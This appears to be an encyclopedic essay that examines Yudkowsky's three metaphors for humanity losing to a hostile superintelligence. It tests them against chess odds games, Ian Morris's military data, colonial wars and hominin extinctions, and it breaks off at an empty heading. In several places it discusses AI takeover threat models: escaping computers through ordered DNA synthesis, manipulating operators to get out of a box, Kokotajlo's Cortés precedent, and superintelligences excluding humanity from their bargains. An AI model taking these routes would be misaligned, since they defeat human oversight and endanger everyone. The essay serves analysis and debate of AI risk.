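# Yudkowsky's comparison of humanity facing superintelligence to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first

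## What Yudkowsky wrote in TIME and what the comparisons are meant to show

The image of the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an opinion essay published in TIME on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist who then led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. He had worked since 2001 on AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act as people would want, and many regard him as a founder of the field. In the essay he argued that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. The eleventh century was one of three comparisons he offered for how badly humanity would do in a fight against such an AI, and he used versions of it before and after 2023.

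Yudkowsky was answering the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nate Soares, the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs with no exception for governments or militaries, a limit on computing power that would be lowered over the years, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

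In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that "the likely result of humanity facing down an opposed superhuman intelligence" would be "a total loss". He offered three "valid metaphors" for this. The first is "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", a chess program far stronger than any human champion. The second is "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". The third is "Australopithecus trying to fight Homo sapiens", the former being a genus of small-brained human relatives that died out more than a million years ago.

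In the essay's next paragraph, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture the opponent as a whole alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people do, starts out inside computers, and finds the creatures around it very stupid and very slow. He tells them not to imagine a bookish thinker who lives on the internet and sends nasty emails. He expects the AI to get out of the computers. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences emailed by customers, and he thinks an AI could use such a service to build artificial life forms or go straight to molecular-scale manufacturing.

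### The argument behind the comparisons

Yudkowsky does not number his premises, but the passage needs three of them:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human, and than humanity as a whole, at almost every mental task.
2. The superintelligence is opposed to us: its aims conflict with human survival or human control.
3. A capability gap that large settles the outcome. (The capability gap is the difference between two sides in what they can bring about, whether it comes from brains, knowledge, tools or numbers.)

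So humanity loses completely.

The comparisons support premise 3. Yudkowsky presents contests whose results nobody doubts and invites the reader to expect the same result wherever the gap is as wide. The comparisons also show how wide a gap he means in premise 1, because his earlier phrase "smarter-than-human" could also describe a much narrower one. A chess program only slightly stronger than the world champion would draw many games with him and lose some. If the first AI to pass human ability does so by a similarly small margin, the comparisons do not apply to it, and Yudkowsky needs a further argument that the margin would grow before anyone could act.

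The comparisons do not support premise 2. They assume hostility from the start, since the child is already playing and the two centuries are already at war. Yudkowsky argues for the premise elsewhere in the essay. He writes that caring about people "could in principle be imbued into an AI", but that nobody currently knows how to do it, and that an AI without that care would have other uses for the atoms in our bodies. He also allows that a species could survive making something much smarter than itself, given precision, preparation and new scientific insight. Someone who expects AI developers to manage this can accept all three comparisons and still expect humanity to survive.

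The comparisons also differ in what the two sides have in common. A child and Stockfish start with the same pieces under the same rules, and only skill separates them. People in the eleventh century had the same brains as people today, so the centuries differ in knowledge and industry. Australopithecus and Homo sapiens have different brains. None of these comparisons exactly fits an AI that starts out inside computers, which would have the better mind but, at first, no factories or armies of its own. Critics who think power comes from technology rather than from intelligence alone will object to the comparisons on that ground.

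### The chess comparison

Chess is the easiest of the three comparisons to test, because people can play the games. Within days of the essay, Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) called chess "a terrible metaphor for the real world". It argued that chess is bounded, with sixty-four squares and a fixed list of legal moves, and symmetric, since both players begin with the same pieces. Chess is also easy to simulate, it said, so a program can improve by playing itself millions of times.

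These objections do not all apply to the same premise. Chess programs became so strong because chess is easy to simulate, and nobody can rehearse a war or a biology experiment a million times overnight. That is a reason to expect superhuman skill in practical affairs to arrive later than superhuman chess. A reader commented under the essay that computers surpassed humans at chess decades ago and general superintelligence had not arrived, which is what one would expect if the messier problem takes more research. The objection therefore affects premise 1, whether and when anyone builds a superintelligence, but not how hard it would be to beat one once it exists.

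Yudkowsky's side answers the objection that chess is bounded by saying that a general AI would not have to stay on the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to build, lists ways to win a real chess game without playing better chess. One can bribe the opponent with candy, drug him, move the pieces while he looks away, or tamper with the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. A companion entry, *rich domain*, defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for us to find all the best ones, and its known rules do not let us prove that a given event cannot happen. Noughts and crosses played purely on paper is not rich, because anyone can learn to draw every game, and no amount of intelligence will beat a person who has. Chess leaves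 more room for skill, and the physical world leaves still more. On this view, the narrowness of chess protects the child, and she would do worse in a contest off the board.

A wider domain may also help the weaker side, though, and a character in Yudkowsky's later parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* comes close to conceding this. A visiting chess master tells a vain club player that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that in so small a universe one player can be "just better than another". He admits that, outside chess, the club player surely knows many things that he himself does not. If that is right, complete superiority is easiest to have in a narrow game, and an AI that beat us at every board game might still not know something that mattered in a war.

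The parable better supports Yudkowsky against another complaint from Pessimists Archive, that he assumes no diminishing returns to intelligence. The club player thinks he and the master belong to the same "top tier", because the most valuable lessons in chess come first and a professional may use a given tactic only 10% better than he does. He loses without ever seeing why. In chess, a player can face near-certain defeat even when each skill has diminishing returns, because small advantages in many skills add up over a game. Whether the same is true of weapons research or persuasion is an empirical question that cannot be settled with a parable.

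The more serious problem is that chess players start with equal pieces, while humanity would start with nearly all of them. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried to measure how much extra pieces help a weaker player by playing Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. On the Elo scale of chess skill, every 400 points of difference multiplies the favourite's odds by ten. titotal is rated about 1100 and Stockfish 14 about 3550, so titotal's chance of winning with equal pieces is roughly one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it played without two bishops, the results were about even. When it played without only a rook, titotal lost some twenty games before getting a draw, and played about thirty more before winning one.

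The method with the extra queen was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. Each even trade makes the remaining advantage proportionally larger and leaves the engine fewer pieces to set traps with. titotal concludes that no level of intelligence can make up for every shortage of resources, and gives the real-world example of a missile on its way to the AI's server farm. titotal also concedes that secrets, new technologies and defections favour the cleverer side outside chess. A commenter on the post added that catching a rogue AI early is itself a contest of wits, because a hostile system would have no reason to reveal itself while it was weak.

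Later engines have undone much of the numerical result. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best replies, so this rule does little to help it choose the move most likely to confuse a person. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, pointed to engines that instead model the opponent as a strong but fallible human. The main examples are special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. One of them started a knight down against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, and beat him 14–2 in fast online games, The Spectator reported.

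The handicaps have grown since. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where club players and masters faced an engine that played without one of its rooks, with ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy. In blitz, where each side has a few minutes, a player now needs nearly the strength of an International Master (about 2400 Elo) to break even against the version that starts without its queen. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes a prize for any strong titled player who could outscore an engine that gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best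 blitz players in the world, won the prize.

Titotal's principle still holds, since a large enough handicap lets a human beat any engine. But the number attached to it is out of date, because the handicap needed depends on how well the engine exploits human error, and it changed a lot in three years. Time to think also helps the human a great deal. At rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates the difference between blitz and slow chess at about 600 Elo points. Against a mind that runs millions of times faster than ours, humanity would be the side short of time. Practice helped in the newer matches too. Xiong had a losing score on his first day and credited his eventual success partly to the many games he had already played against the queen-odds engine. In Yudkowsky's essay, humanity gets no such practice, because he thinks it would not survive its first loss.

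We cannot tell from chess whether humanity's head start would in practice be equivalent to a knight or to several queens.

### Whether a metaphor can be evidence

In 2008, Yudkowsky himself distrusted analogies. He and the economist Robin Hanson were debating on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI that improved itself could suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008). Hanson thought this unlikely, based on studies of how economies had grown after the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky held that nothing in the past was similar enough to a self-improving AI for analogy to be useful, and that one had to model the causes directly.

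Hanson replied on 19 November with a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He described an abstraction as ignoring some details of a thing in order to stress others, with the choice of details depending on the question. A hammer's length and the mass of its head determine how hard it hits, while its length and conductivity explain why nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm. Comparing a hammer to a mask because they share a texture is sensible when deciding what to hang on a wall, but superficial when estimating the weight of a tool kit. Hanson argued that analogies go wrong when the features they keep offer too little insight for their purpose. He thought growth economists kept the right features for predicting the arrival of machine minds.

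Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He wrote that to put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under a single word "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there", so one has to ask where the grouping came from. A person can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because they know what its poison, coniine, does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second kind of prediction doesn't require having seen a similar death, and Yudkowsky trusted it for events without precedent. He added that the conclusions in Hanson's hammer examples all came from examining the hammer itself, not from its likeness to something else. Hanson, unpersuaded, replied in the comments that everything is new to us at some point, and that thousands of researchers had tested the abstractions of growth economics over decades,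 whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own largely by himself.

Fifteen years later Yudkowsky published three analogies in TIME and called them valid. In comments he exchanged with Hanson in 2008, he had already compared self-improving AI to one past event, the dawn of life, but only to convey how large an event he had in mind, and he disclaimed any extrapolation from it. Read as illustrations of the size of the gap, the comparisons in TIME stay within that limit, so they are less of a reversal than they seem.

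When the comparisons are used to support premise 3, Yudkowsky's own standard requires a cause that would also operate between an AI and humanity. Hanson's standard requires much the same, because he would ask whether the features a comparison keeps are the ones that decide such contests. In chess, the stronger player wins by foreseeing the consequences of moves further ahead and with fewer mistakes. That cause carries over to the extent that an AI could foresee what people, armies and laboratories will do as well as an engine foresees positions on a board. In the century comparison, the causes are knowledge and industry. Unlike the chess comparison, this one can draw on real wars between societies with very unequal shares of both.

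## The eleventh century against the twenty-first

The century comparison claims both that the later side has far more force and that the earlier side can't foresee what will defeat it. These claims need separate evidence because either can be true without the other. People who have watched newsreels of tanks know what they face when tanks attack them, and a poisoner with an unfamiliar toxin may have no army. In TIME, Yudkowsky names the two centuries without elaborating. Elsewhere he has used the image mainly to make the claim about foresight, and his usual example is an air conditioner.

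### Why a medieval reader would not expect cold air

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines people in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river and run it over surfaces indoors, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner unless someone ran the machine or explained it.

A very clever eleventh-century reader with a complete blueprint of an air conditioner would have no reason to predict that it produces cold air. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and the gas gives off heat outdoors until it condenses into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow opening into a region of lower pressure, where it evaporates and turns very cold, and a fan blows the room's air across the cold pipes. The design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody in the eleventh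 century knew, and the compressor runs on electricity, which nobody then could generate.

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice at chess, though the novice can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Strong cognitive uncontainability also requires that the agent know facts we lack and be able to win by means we would not recognise as workable even if someone showed them to us in advance. One could test for it by showing the weaker side the whole plan and asking how likely it is to succeed. If they rate its chances as poor, and change their minds only on learning some further fact about the world, the planner is strongly uncontainable for them.

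The rules of chess are fully known, so someone who receives Stockfish's winning plan, with its answer to every defence, can play it through and see that it wins. The century comparison adds the possibility that a plan relies on facts its recipient has not discovered.

The dates in Yudkowsky's example vary. He has also set it between the tenth century and the twentieth, and *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, uses the thirteenth. Answering questions after a TED talk in 2023, he returned to the eleventh and added that people who managed to build the air conditioner would still be surprised when cold air came out. This version works with any period before the relevant physics was known.

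The more important change in *AGI Ruin* is that item 36 applies the air conditioner example to the human mind, which we understand poorly and which is already subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and mania. Yudkowsky infers that a superintelligence could influence people by methods that would look to us like magic. He concludes that "boxing" an AI (sealing it inside a computer and limiting what it can send out) can work only on fairly weak systems, because stronger ones could get out by influencing their human operators.

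By 2025, Yudkowsky's examples had shifted from machines to weapons. In *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), an interview on the podcast Modern Wisdom, he describes Aztecs on the coast who see a ship larger than any they could build. One counts how many warriors it could carry and feels safe. Another wonders whether people who build better ships might also have better weapons, perhaps sticks that make a noise and cause a man to fall over, and the others ask where he got such an idea. Yudkowsky then imagines people in 1825 who learn that a portal to 2025 is about to open. They are confident because their soldiers are brave and only a few men could fit through the portal, but a tank comes out, and then a nuclear weapon.

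The worried Aztec reasons better than his neighbours, even though he doesn't know how a gun works. He sees one advance his own people could not have made and infers that there are probably others. This is the most useful form of the argument because it lets the weaker side expect a surprise without predicting what it will be.

### How much is left to be surprised by

Yudkowsky has given reasons for and against thinking that a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable for us. One reason in favour is that some domains are complicated and only partly known, and his main example is human psychology. He also argues by induction that, since the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth even though the people in both were human, it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

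He allows, however, that we know some domains well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and understand how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so we can be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. He draws another, weaker limit from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of anyone else in so large and old a universe. Faster-than-light travel would deepen the puzzle by letting distant civilisations reach us more easily, so the paradox is some evidence that even the most capable agents can't travel that fast. He also accepts that no agent is uncontainable at everything, and noughts and crosses is the obvious exception.

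The chemistry example weakens the induction. People in the eleventh century had no working theory of gases, heat or electricity. We have good theories of all three, so a machine that surprised us as much as an air conditioner would have surprised them is less likely to depend on an unknown law of everyday physics. But strong uncontainability does not require a new law. A drug that made people unusually trusting would obey known chemistry but depend on facts about the brain that nobody has found. *AGI Ruin* also gives a reason to be cautious about assuming limits. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He hears this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI program, learned to predict how they fold.

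So the case for unforeseeable means is strong for biology and psychology and weak for basic chemistry. Yudkowsky also cannot give an example of such means, because any method he can describe to an audience is one that people can foresee. The methods he does describe (a virus that makes people easier to persuade, machines built from stronger bonds than those in proteins) attract criticism on their details. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, finds the same difficulty in their chapter on how humanity would lose: readers may get stuck on the implausibility of one scenario and forget that only one of many routes has to work. Quirk can't think of a better way to make the case, and accepts its conclusion that a superintelligence could defeat us. A sceptic can fairly reply that the argument is hard to test, because refuting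 every example would not refute it.

### Measuring the difference in force

The claim about force is easier to check. The historian Ian Morris has estimated war-making capacity from 4000 BCE to 2000 CE, as one of four parts of an index of social development. He defines it as the destructive power available to a society, measured by the number of fighters it can field, adjusted for the range and force of their weapons, the speed and mass with which it can deploy them, its defences and its logistics. He also tries to allow for morale, leadership and the ability of armies to learn.

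Morris gave United States forces in 2000, the strongest in the West, the maximum of 250 points. He then worked backwards, judging how many times stronger each period was than the one before. His "West" includes Europe, Byzantium, the Turkish empires and later America, and his "East" is mainly China and Japan.

| Year | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1000 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1500 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
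| 1800 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1900 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 12.50 |

On these figures, the strongest forces of 2000 had between 3,000 and 4,000 times the capacity of the strongest forces of 1000. Morris calls his ratio of 50 to 1 for the twentieth century a guess and thinks 100 to 1 is about as plausible, which would double the total. He also warns that states build armies to fight particular enemies in particular places, so a comparison between armies that could never meet is necessarily abstract. These caveats don't change the basic result. A single Soviet missile of the 1960s could carry more than thirty times the explosive power that the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in three years of bombing, while the eleventh century did not have gunpowder artillery.

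Nearly all of the increase came after 1800. The Western score rose about eightfold (three doublings) between 1000 and 1800, then five hundredfold (nine doublings) by 2000. Yudkowsky can therefore replace a thousand years with two hundred in his story of the portal and lose little. The gap comes from the industrial revolution, not from the passage of time. The West of the year 1000 scored half as much as the Rome of Augustus, so a contest between the first century and the eleventh would have favoured the earlier side. The comparison carries over to AI only if a superintelligence could bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution.

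Greater destructive power also doesn't guarantee control. Morris notes that the United States crushed Iraq's conventional forces in 1991 and 2003, then had great trouble in Iraq and Afghanistan against enemies with simple weapons. He suspects that poor strategy explains this at least as much as any limit on Western power, but the recent revolution in precision weapons has helped much less with occupying a country than with beating its army. These cases offer less comfort if the winner is an AI with no use for people, because it would not need to keep the population alive, working and reasonably obedient, as an occupier does.

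### Wars between unequal sides

No two societies a thousand years apart in development have fought a war. A British officer who saw Chinese troops in the 1840s thought they looked like the pictures in a fourteenth-century chronicle come to life, but Morris believes the officer exaggerated, and scores the West of 1800 at only about four times China. The widest gap between East and West on his scale is 20 to 1, in 2000. Real wars can therefore show how technology, numbers and politics combine when the difference is moderate, but not what happens at 3,000 to 1.

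They can also test a claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The two expect a superintelligence to use technology we did not think possible, and say this has usually happened when groups at different technological levels met. "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns," they write in a passage Quirk quotes.

**Mexico, 1519–21.** In the traditional story, Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire with better weapons, tactics and courage. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that Cortés was a precedent for an AI takeover. He thought the Spaniards' technology was better than their opponents', but not vastly better, and that they also relied on diplomacy and cunning to win. If a few hundred men could take over a large, populous region this way, an AI might too, without first acquiring an army of its own.

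The historian Matthew Restall rejects the traditional story of the Spanish conquest. An archaeologist writing for Oxford University Press (2021) also calls it a myth, because it omits the tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as guides, translators and warriors. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that the conquistadors' native allies vastly outnumbered them and that the conquest was in many respects a civil war. HistoryNet reports that in his later book on Cortés and Montezuma, Cortés mostly just survived that war, and smallpox from Europe contributed to the outcome. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall portrays Montezuma as a canny strategist who let the Spaniards in because he thought he could use them to strengthen his own rule. The ships that Cortés built for the siege of the Aztec capital also depended on native labour.

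Restall's account weakens the version of the argument that relies on guns. If local rivalries decided the war, the gap in weapons did not, and better relations between the Aztecs and their neighbours might have changed the result. It does less damage to Kokotajlo's version and may even support it. Many of the allies pursued their own aims and had reason to think they were using the Spaniards, yet Spain ended up ruling them as well. An AI that began with no body and no factories would need human help, and the newcomers in Mexico found plenty of local help. Smallpox fits neither version well. It killed by a mechanism the Aztecs could not have foreseen, but the Spaniards did not understand it either, so it is not an example of a more capable side using what it knows.

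Weapons decided the Battle of Omdurman in 1898. General Kitchener brought 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops up the Nile to destroy the Mahdist state, which was Islamic and ruled Sudan. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* lists 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim machine guns on Kitchener's side, including those on his ten steamers. His troops faced an army of perhaps 50,000. Most of the Mahdists carried spears, swords and antique rifles, according to HistoryNet, and Kitchener's artillery opened fire on them from 3,000 yards. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* puts the Mahdist dead at 10,000 and Kitchener's at 48, a ratio of about 200 to 1.

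The Mahdists lost at Omdurman because even the obsolete rifles of Kitchener's Egyptian soldiers could stop an attack at 500 yards, well beyond the effective range of the best-armed Mahdists. Surprise had little to do with it, since the Mahdists owned rifles themselves and knew what they did. The winners were in real danger only once, when a cavalry regiment, the 21st Lancers, made a rash charge that gave up the advantage of distance. Omdurman is good evidence that a large enough difference in force can beat superior numbers, even when the losing side understands the weapons used against it.

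Italy was far ahead of Ethiopia on any measure of industry, but it invaded and was defeated at Adwa in 1896. Some 17,000 troops under Italian command met an Ethiopian army of around 100,000, about six times as many. Italy also had little advantage in the weapons that reached the battlefield. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles abroad, and Italy itself had supplied some of them while it still hoped to make him a client. About 6,000 of the invading force died. The Ethiopians also lost thousands of men, but Italy recognised their independence that same year.

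Japan closed a wider gap in a similar way. Western warships forced its ports open in the 1850s, and in 1880 its navy had only a fortieth of Britain's tonnage. By 1900 it had almost a fifth, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

These successes depended on time and on someone willing to sell or teach. The people of the eleventh century could not have bought a tank from a rival faction of the twenty-first. Humanity might be better placed if several superintelligences existed and at least one would trade with it. Someone who expects such competition has reason to think Adwa is relevant. Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing in *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligences with different aims would bargain with one another and leave humanity out, because people can't reliably check the reasoning of such minds and so can't take part in agreements that depend on it. Nineteenth-century arms sales can't confirm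 or refute this prediction about AI systems.

Of these wars, only the one in Mexico gives much support to the claim that the stronger side usually wins by means its opponents had thought impossible, and even there the unfamiliar weapons were not decisive. The wars better support the claim that more force tends to win, if force means what each side can bring to the field rather than its general level of development. Early in the eleventh century, for example, China's Song dynasty had perhaps a million men under arms and a richer, better organised society than the steppe nomads, but Morris judges that the nomads could still muster more military power.

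None of these wars killed everyone on the losing side. The Aztec empire and the Mahdist state disappeared and very many people died, but the defeated peoples survived. The winners had reasons to keep them alive: Spain wanted labour, tribute and converts, and Britain wanted a Sudan it could govern. Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction therefore requires both a gap in force and a winner with no such reasons. In the Modern Wisdom interview, he argues that a superintelligence would be such a winner. He wrote in TIME that it would have other uses for our atoms, and he also suggests that it might kill people as a side effect of covering the planet with factories, or because they could build a rival.

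## Australopithecus against Homo sapiens

Australopithecus was a genus of African hominins, the group made up of humans and every extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. According to the published dates in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024), its oldest species appeared 4.2 million years ago and its youngest just under 2 million years ago. These hominins walked upright but were small. *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* (Shea, 2026) lists the best-known eastern African species as 105 to 151 cm tall and 29 to 42 kg.

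Australopithecus had a brain about the size of an ape's. The figures below for apes and Australopithecus come from *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* (Macho, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026), and those for Paranthropus, early Homo and Homo erectus come from Shea.

| Group | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 307–461 |
| Gorilla | 372–623 |
| Australopithecus africanus | 391–568 |
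| Paranthropus (eastern Africa) | 400–550 |
| Early Homo | mostly 500–800 |
| Homo erectus | 750–1,000 |
| Homo sapiens today | about 1,300 on average |

The earliest physical evidence of tool use is 3.3 million years old, according to *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* (Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini, 2026). The oldest Homo fossils date from about 2.8 million years ago, so an earlier hominin probably made the first stone tools. Australopithecus is an obvious candidate, though archaeologists can rarely tie early tools to a particular species. The methods were simple, such as hitting one stone with another to break off sharp flakes. Any tools of wood or other plant material would have rotted.

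No Australopithecus ever fought a Homo sapiens, so the comparison is a thought experiment. After correcting for gaps in the fossil record, van Holstein and Foley estimate that our species arose about 330,000 years ago, well over a million years after the last Australopithecus. The outcome of such a fight seems obvious if the humans have rifles, but less so if they have only their brains, and much of the dispute is about the latter case.

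### A gap that teaching cannot close

The comparison between Australopithecus and Homo sapiens adds a difference in mental ability to the difference in knowledge between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries. A patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to an eleventh-century scholar, but presumably no teacher could have taught physics to Australopithecus.

We can't test Australopithecus because it is extinct, but chimpanzees have brains of similar size and are a reasonable guide. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that humans grasp some concepts chimpanzees can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven. He also presents the view that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even with a million years and a device that copied skills from one chimpanzee's brain to another's.

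We don't know whether some concepts are as far beyond us as the number thirty-seven is beyond a chimpanzee. In his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), Greg Egan supposes a "General Intelligence Theorem", which says that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. The idea comes from the theory of computation, where a universal machine can imitate any other machine if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that imitating a mind is different from understanding what it understands. An immortal person who couldn't follow linear algebra could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, and still wouldn't follow linear algebra. He concedes that every future technology we can imagine seems to be within human grasp. But this is weak evidence, because we wouldn't be able to imagine a technology that was beyond our grasp.

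If Egan's theorem were true, the century comparison would describe our position better than the Australopithecus comparison, because we could in principle learn whatever a superintelligence knew. That ability might not help much in a war, where the other side has no reason to teach us. It would matter more beforehand, when people are deciding whether to trust an AI's plan and can still ask for an explanation.

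### The nearest real cases

Australopithecus overlapped with early members of our genus, Homo. *Joshua Robinson co-author on a Nature article* (Boston University, 2025) reports fossils from the Afar region of Ethiopia that place Homo there 2.78 and 2.59 million years ago and Australopithecus 2.63 million years ago. The fossils don't show how the two interacted.

Researchers know more about Paranthropus boisei, a heavy-jawed relative of Australopithecus that lived in eastern Africa from about 2.3 to 1.3 million years ago. For the last half-million years of that period it lived alongside Homo erectus, whose brain was nearly twice as large. The palaeontologist Louis Leakey and his colleagues once suggested that P. boisei had been a victim of an earlier species, Homo habilis. Quinn and Lepre (2021), in *Contracting eastern African C4 grasslands during the extinction of Paranthropus boisei*, doubt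 that Homo was the main cause of its extinction. Chemical traces in its teeth show that P. boisei ate mainly plants such as tropical grasses and sedges, while Homo ate a mixed diet. Ancient soils in Kenya's Turkana Basin show that grassland shrank at around the time P. boisei vanished. Quinn and Lepre think that grazing animals outcompeted it for what was left, though they accept that some Homo populations may also have taken some of its food.

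Harvard University's *Fossil footprints offer evidence of two human species living, interacting together* describes tracks that Homo erectus and P. boisei left on the same lakeshore about 1.5 million years ago, and other sites that show the two species living close together over 200,000 years. The researchers infer that competition between them was low or neutral.

If hominins drove one another extinct, extinctions should have risen when more hominin species were alive. Van Holstein and Foley found no clear link for Australopithecus and Paranthropus, which fits a larger role for climate. But counting species would not reveal whether one of them was unusually dangerous to the others. Early Homo may have been more dangerous to other animals. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* attributes the loss of large carnivores mainly to hominins, who first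 scavenged and stole the carnivores' kills and later hunted the same prey. If so, a cleverer species destroyed others as a side effect of getting food, though better legs and tools contributed as well as brains.

Shea observes that the first appearance of Homo sapiens in a region tends to coincide with the last appearance of other hominins there, with a few exceptions. Neanderthals had lived in Eurasia for some 400,000 years when they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, as modern humans moved in. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues attributed the extinction to competition in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), after finding that the two populations exploited similar niches.

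Most specialists now give competition less weight. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 respondents, most of them academic researchers, to rate possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competition 2.40. Small population size scored highest, at 4.44, while a cognitive advantage for modern humans scored only 2.19. The questionnaire didn't list interbreeding, but two respondents wrote in that modern humans had partly absorbed the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* develops that idea by modelling how repeated small migrations could gradually dilute the Neanderthals' genes. These causes can work together. A small population that might have survived on its own could still have failed once newcomers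 took some of its land.

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, so their fate is little evidence of what happens when the gap between minds is wide. Homo naledi is a better test. This southern African species had a brain of 465 to 610 ml, not much more than Australopithecus, and was still alive about 300,000 years ago, when Homo sapiens was emerging. It had survived for a long time while relatives with bigger brains existed, which suggests that a large difference in brain size doesn't quickly lead to extinction, though modern humans at that time didn't have weapons like rifles.

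### What Yudkowsky infers from hominin brains

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that intelligence doesn't have steeply diminishing returns. If it did, each improvement in hominin minds should have required far more brain tissue, or far more time, than the one before, and he argues that this didn't happen. His argument doesn't depend on whether one hominin species killed off another.

Yudkowsky estimates that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works, because selection can change an organ's size quickly, and humans would have evolved much sooner if size were all that mattered. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and more thinking brought little benefit, the brain should evolve to be smaller and use less energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so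 more thinking must have been worth the extra energy.

Yudkowsky puts roughly 3.2 million years between Australopithecus and Homo erectus, and 1.8 million between Homo erectus and Homo sapiens. He admits that these markers are somewhat arbitrary and that selection on brains probably intensified, which would pack more evolution into the later period. He responds with a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N* and, if it does, takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to some 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years. So if later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny benefits,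 hardly any would have spread.

This is good evidence that greater cleverness kept leading to more descendants. It is weaker evidence that greater cleverness also brought more power over the world, because a hominin slightly better at attracting mates or outwitting rivals can leave many more descendants without being much better at anything else. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem for sexual selection. It is more serious if the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is right, and hominins became clever by competing with one another. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* considers both this explanation for the runaway growth of human brains and another, that brains grew because there was more and more to learn from other people.

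### Brains or culture

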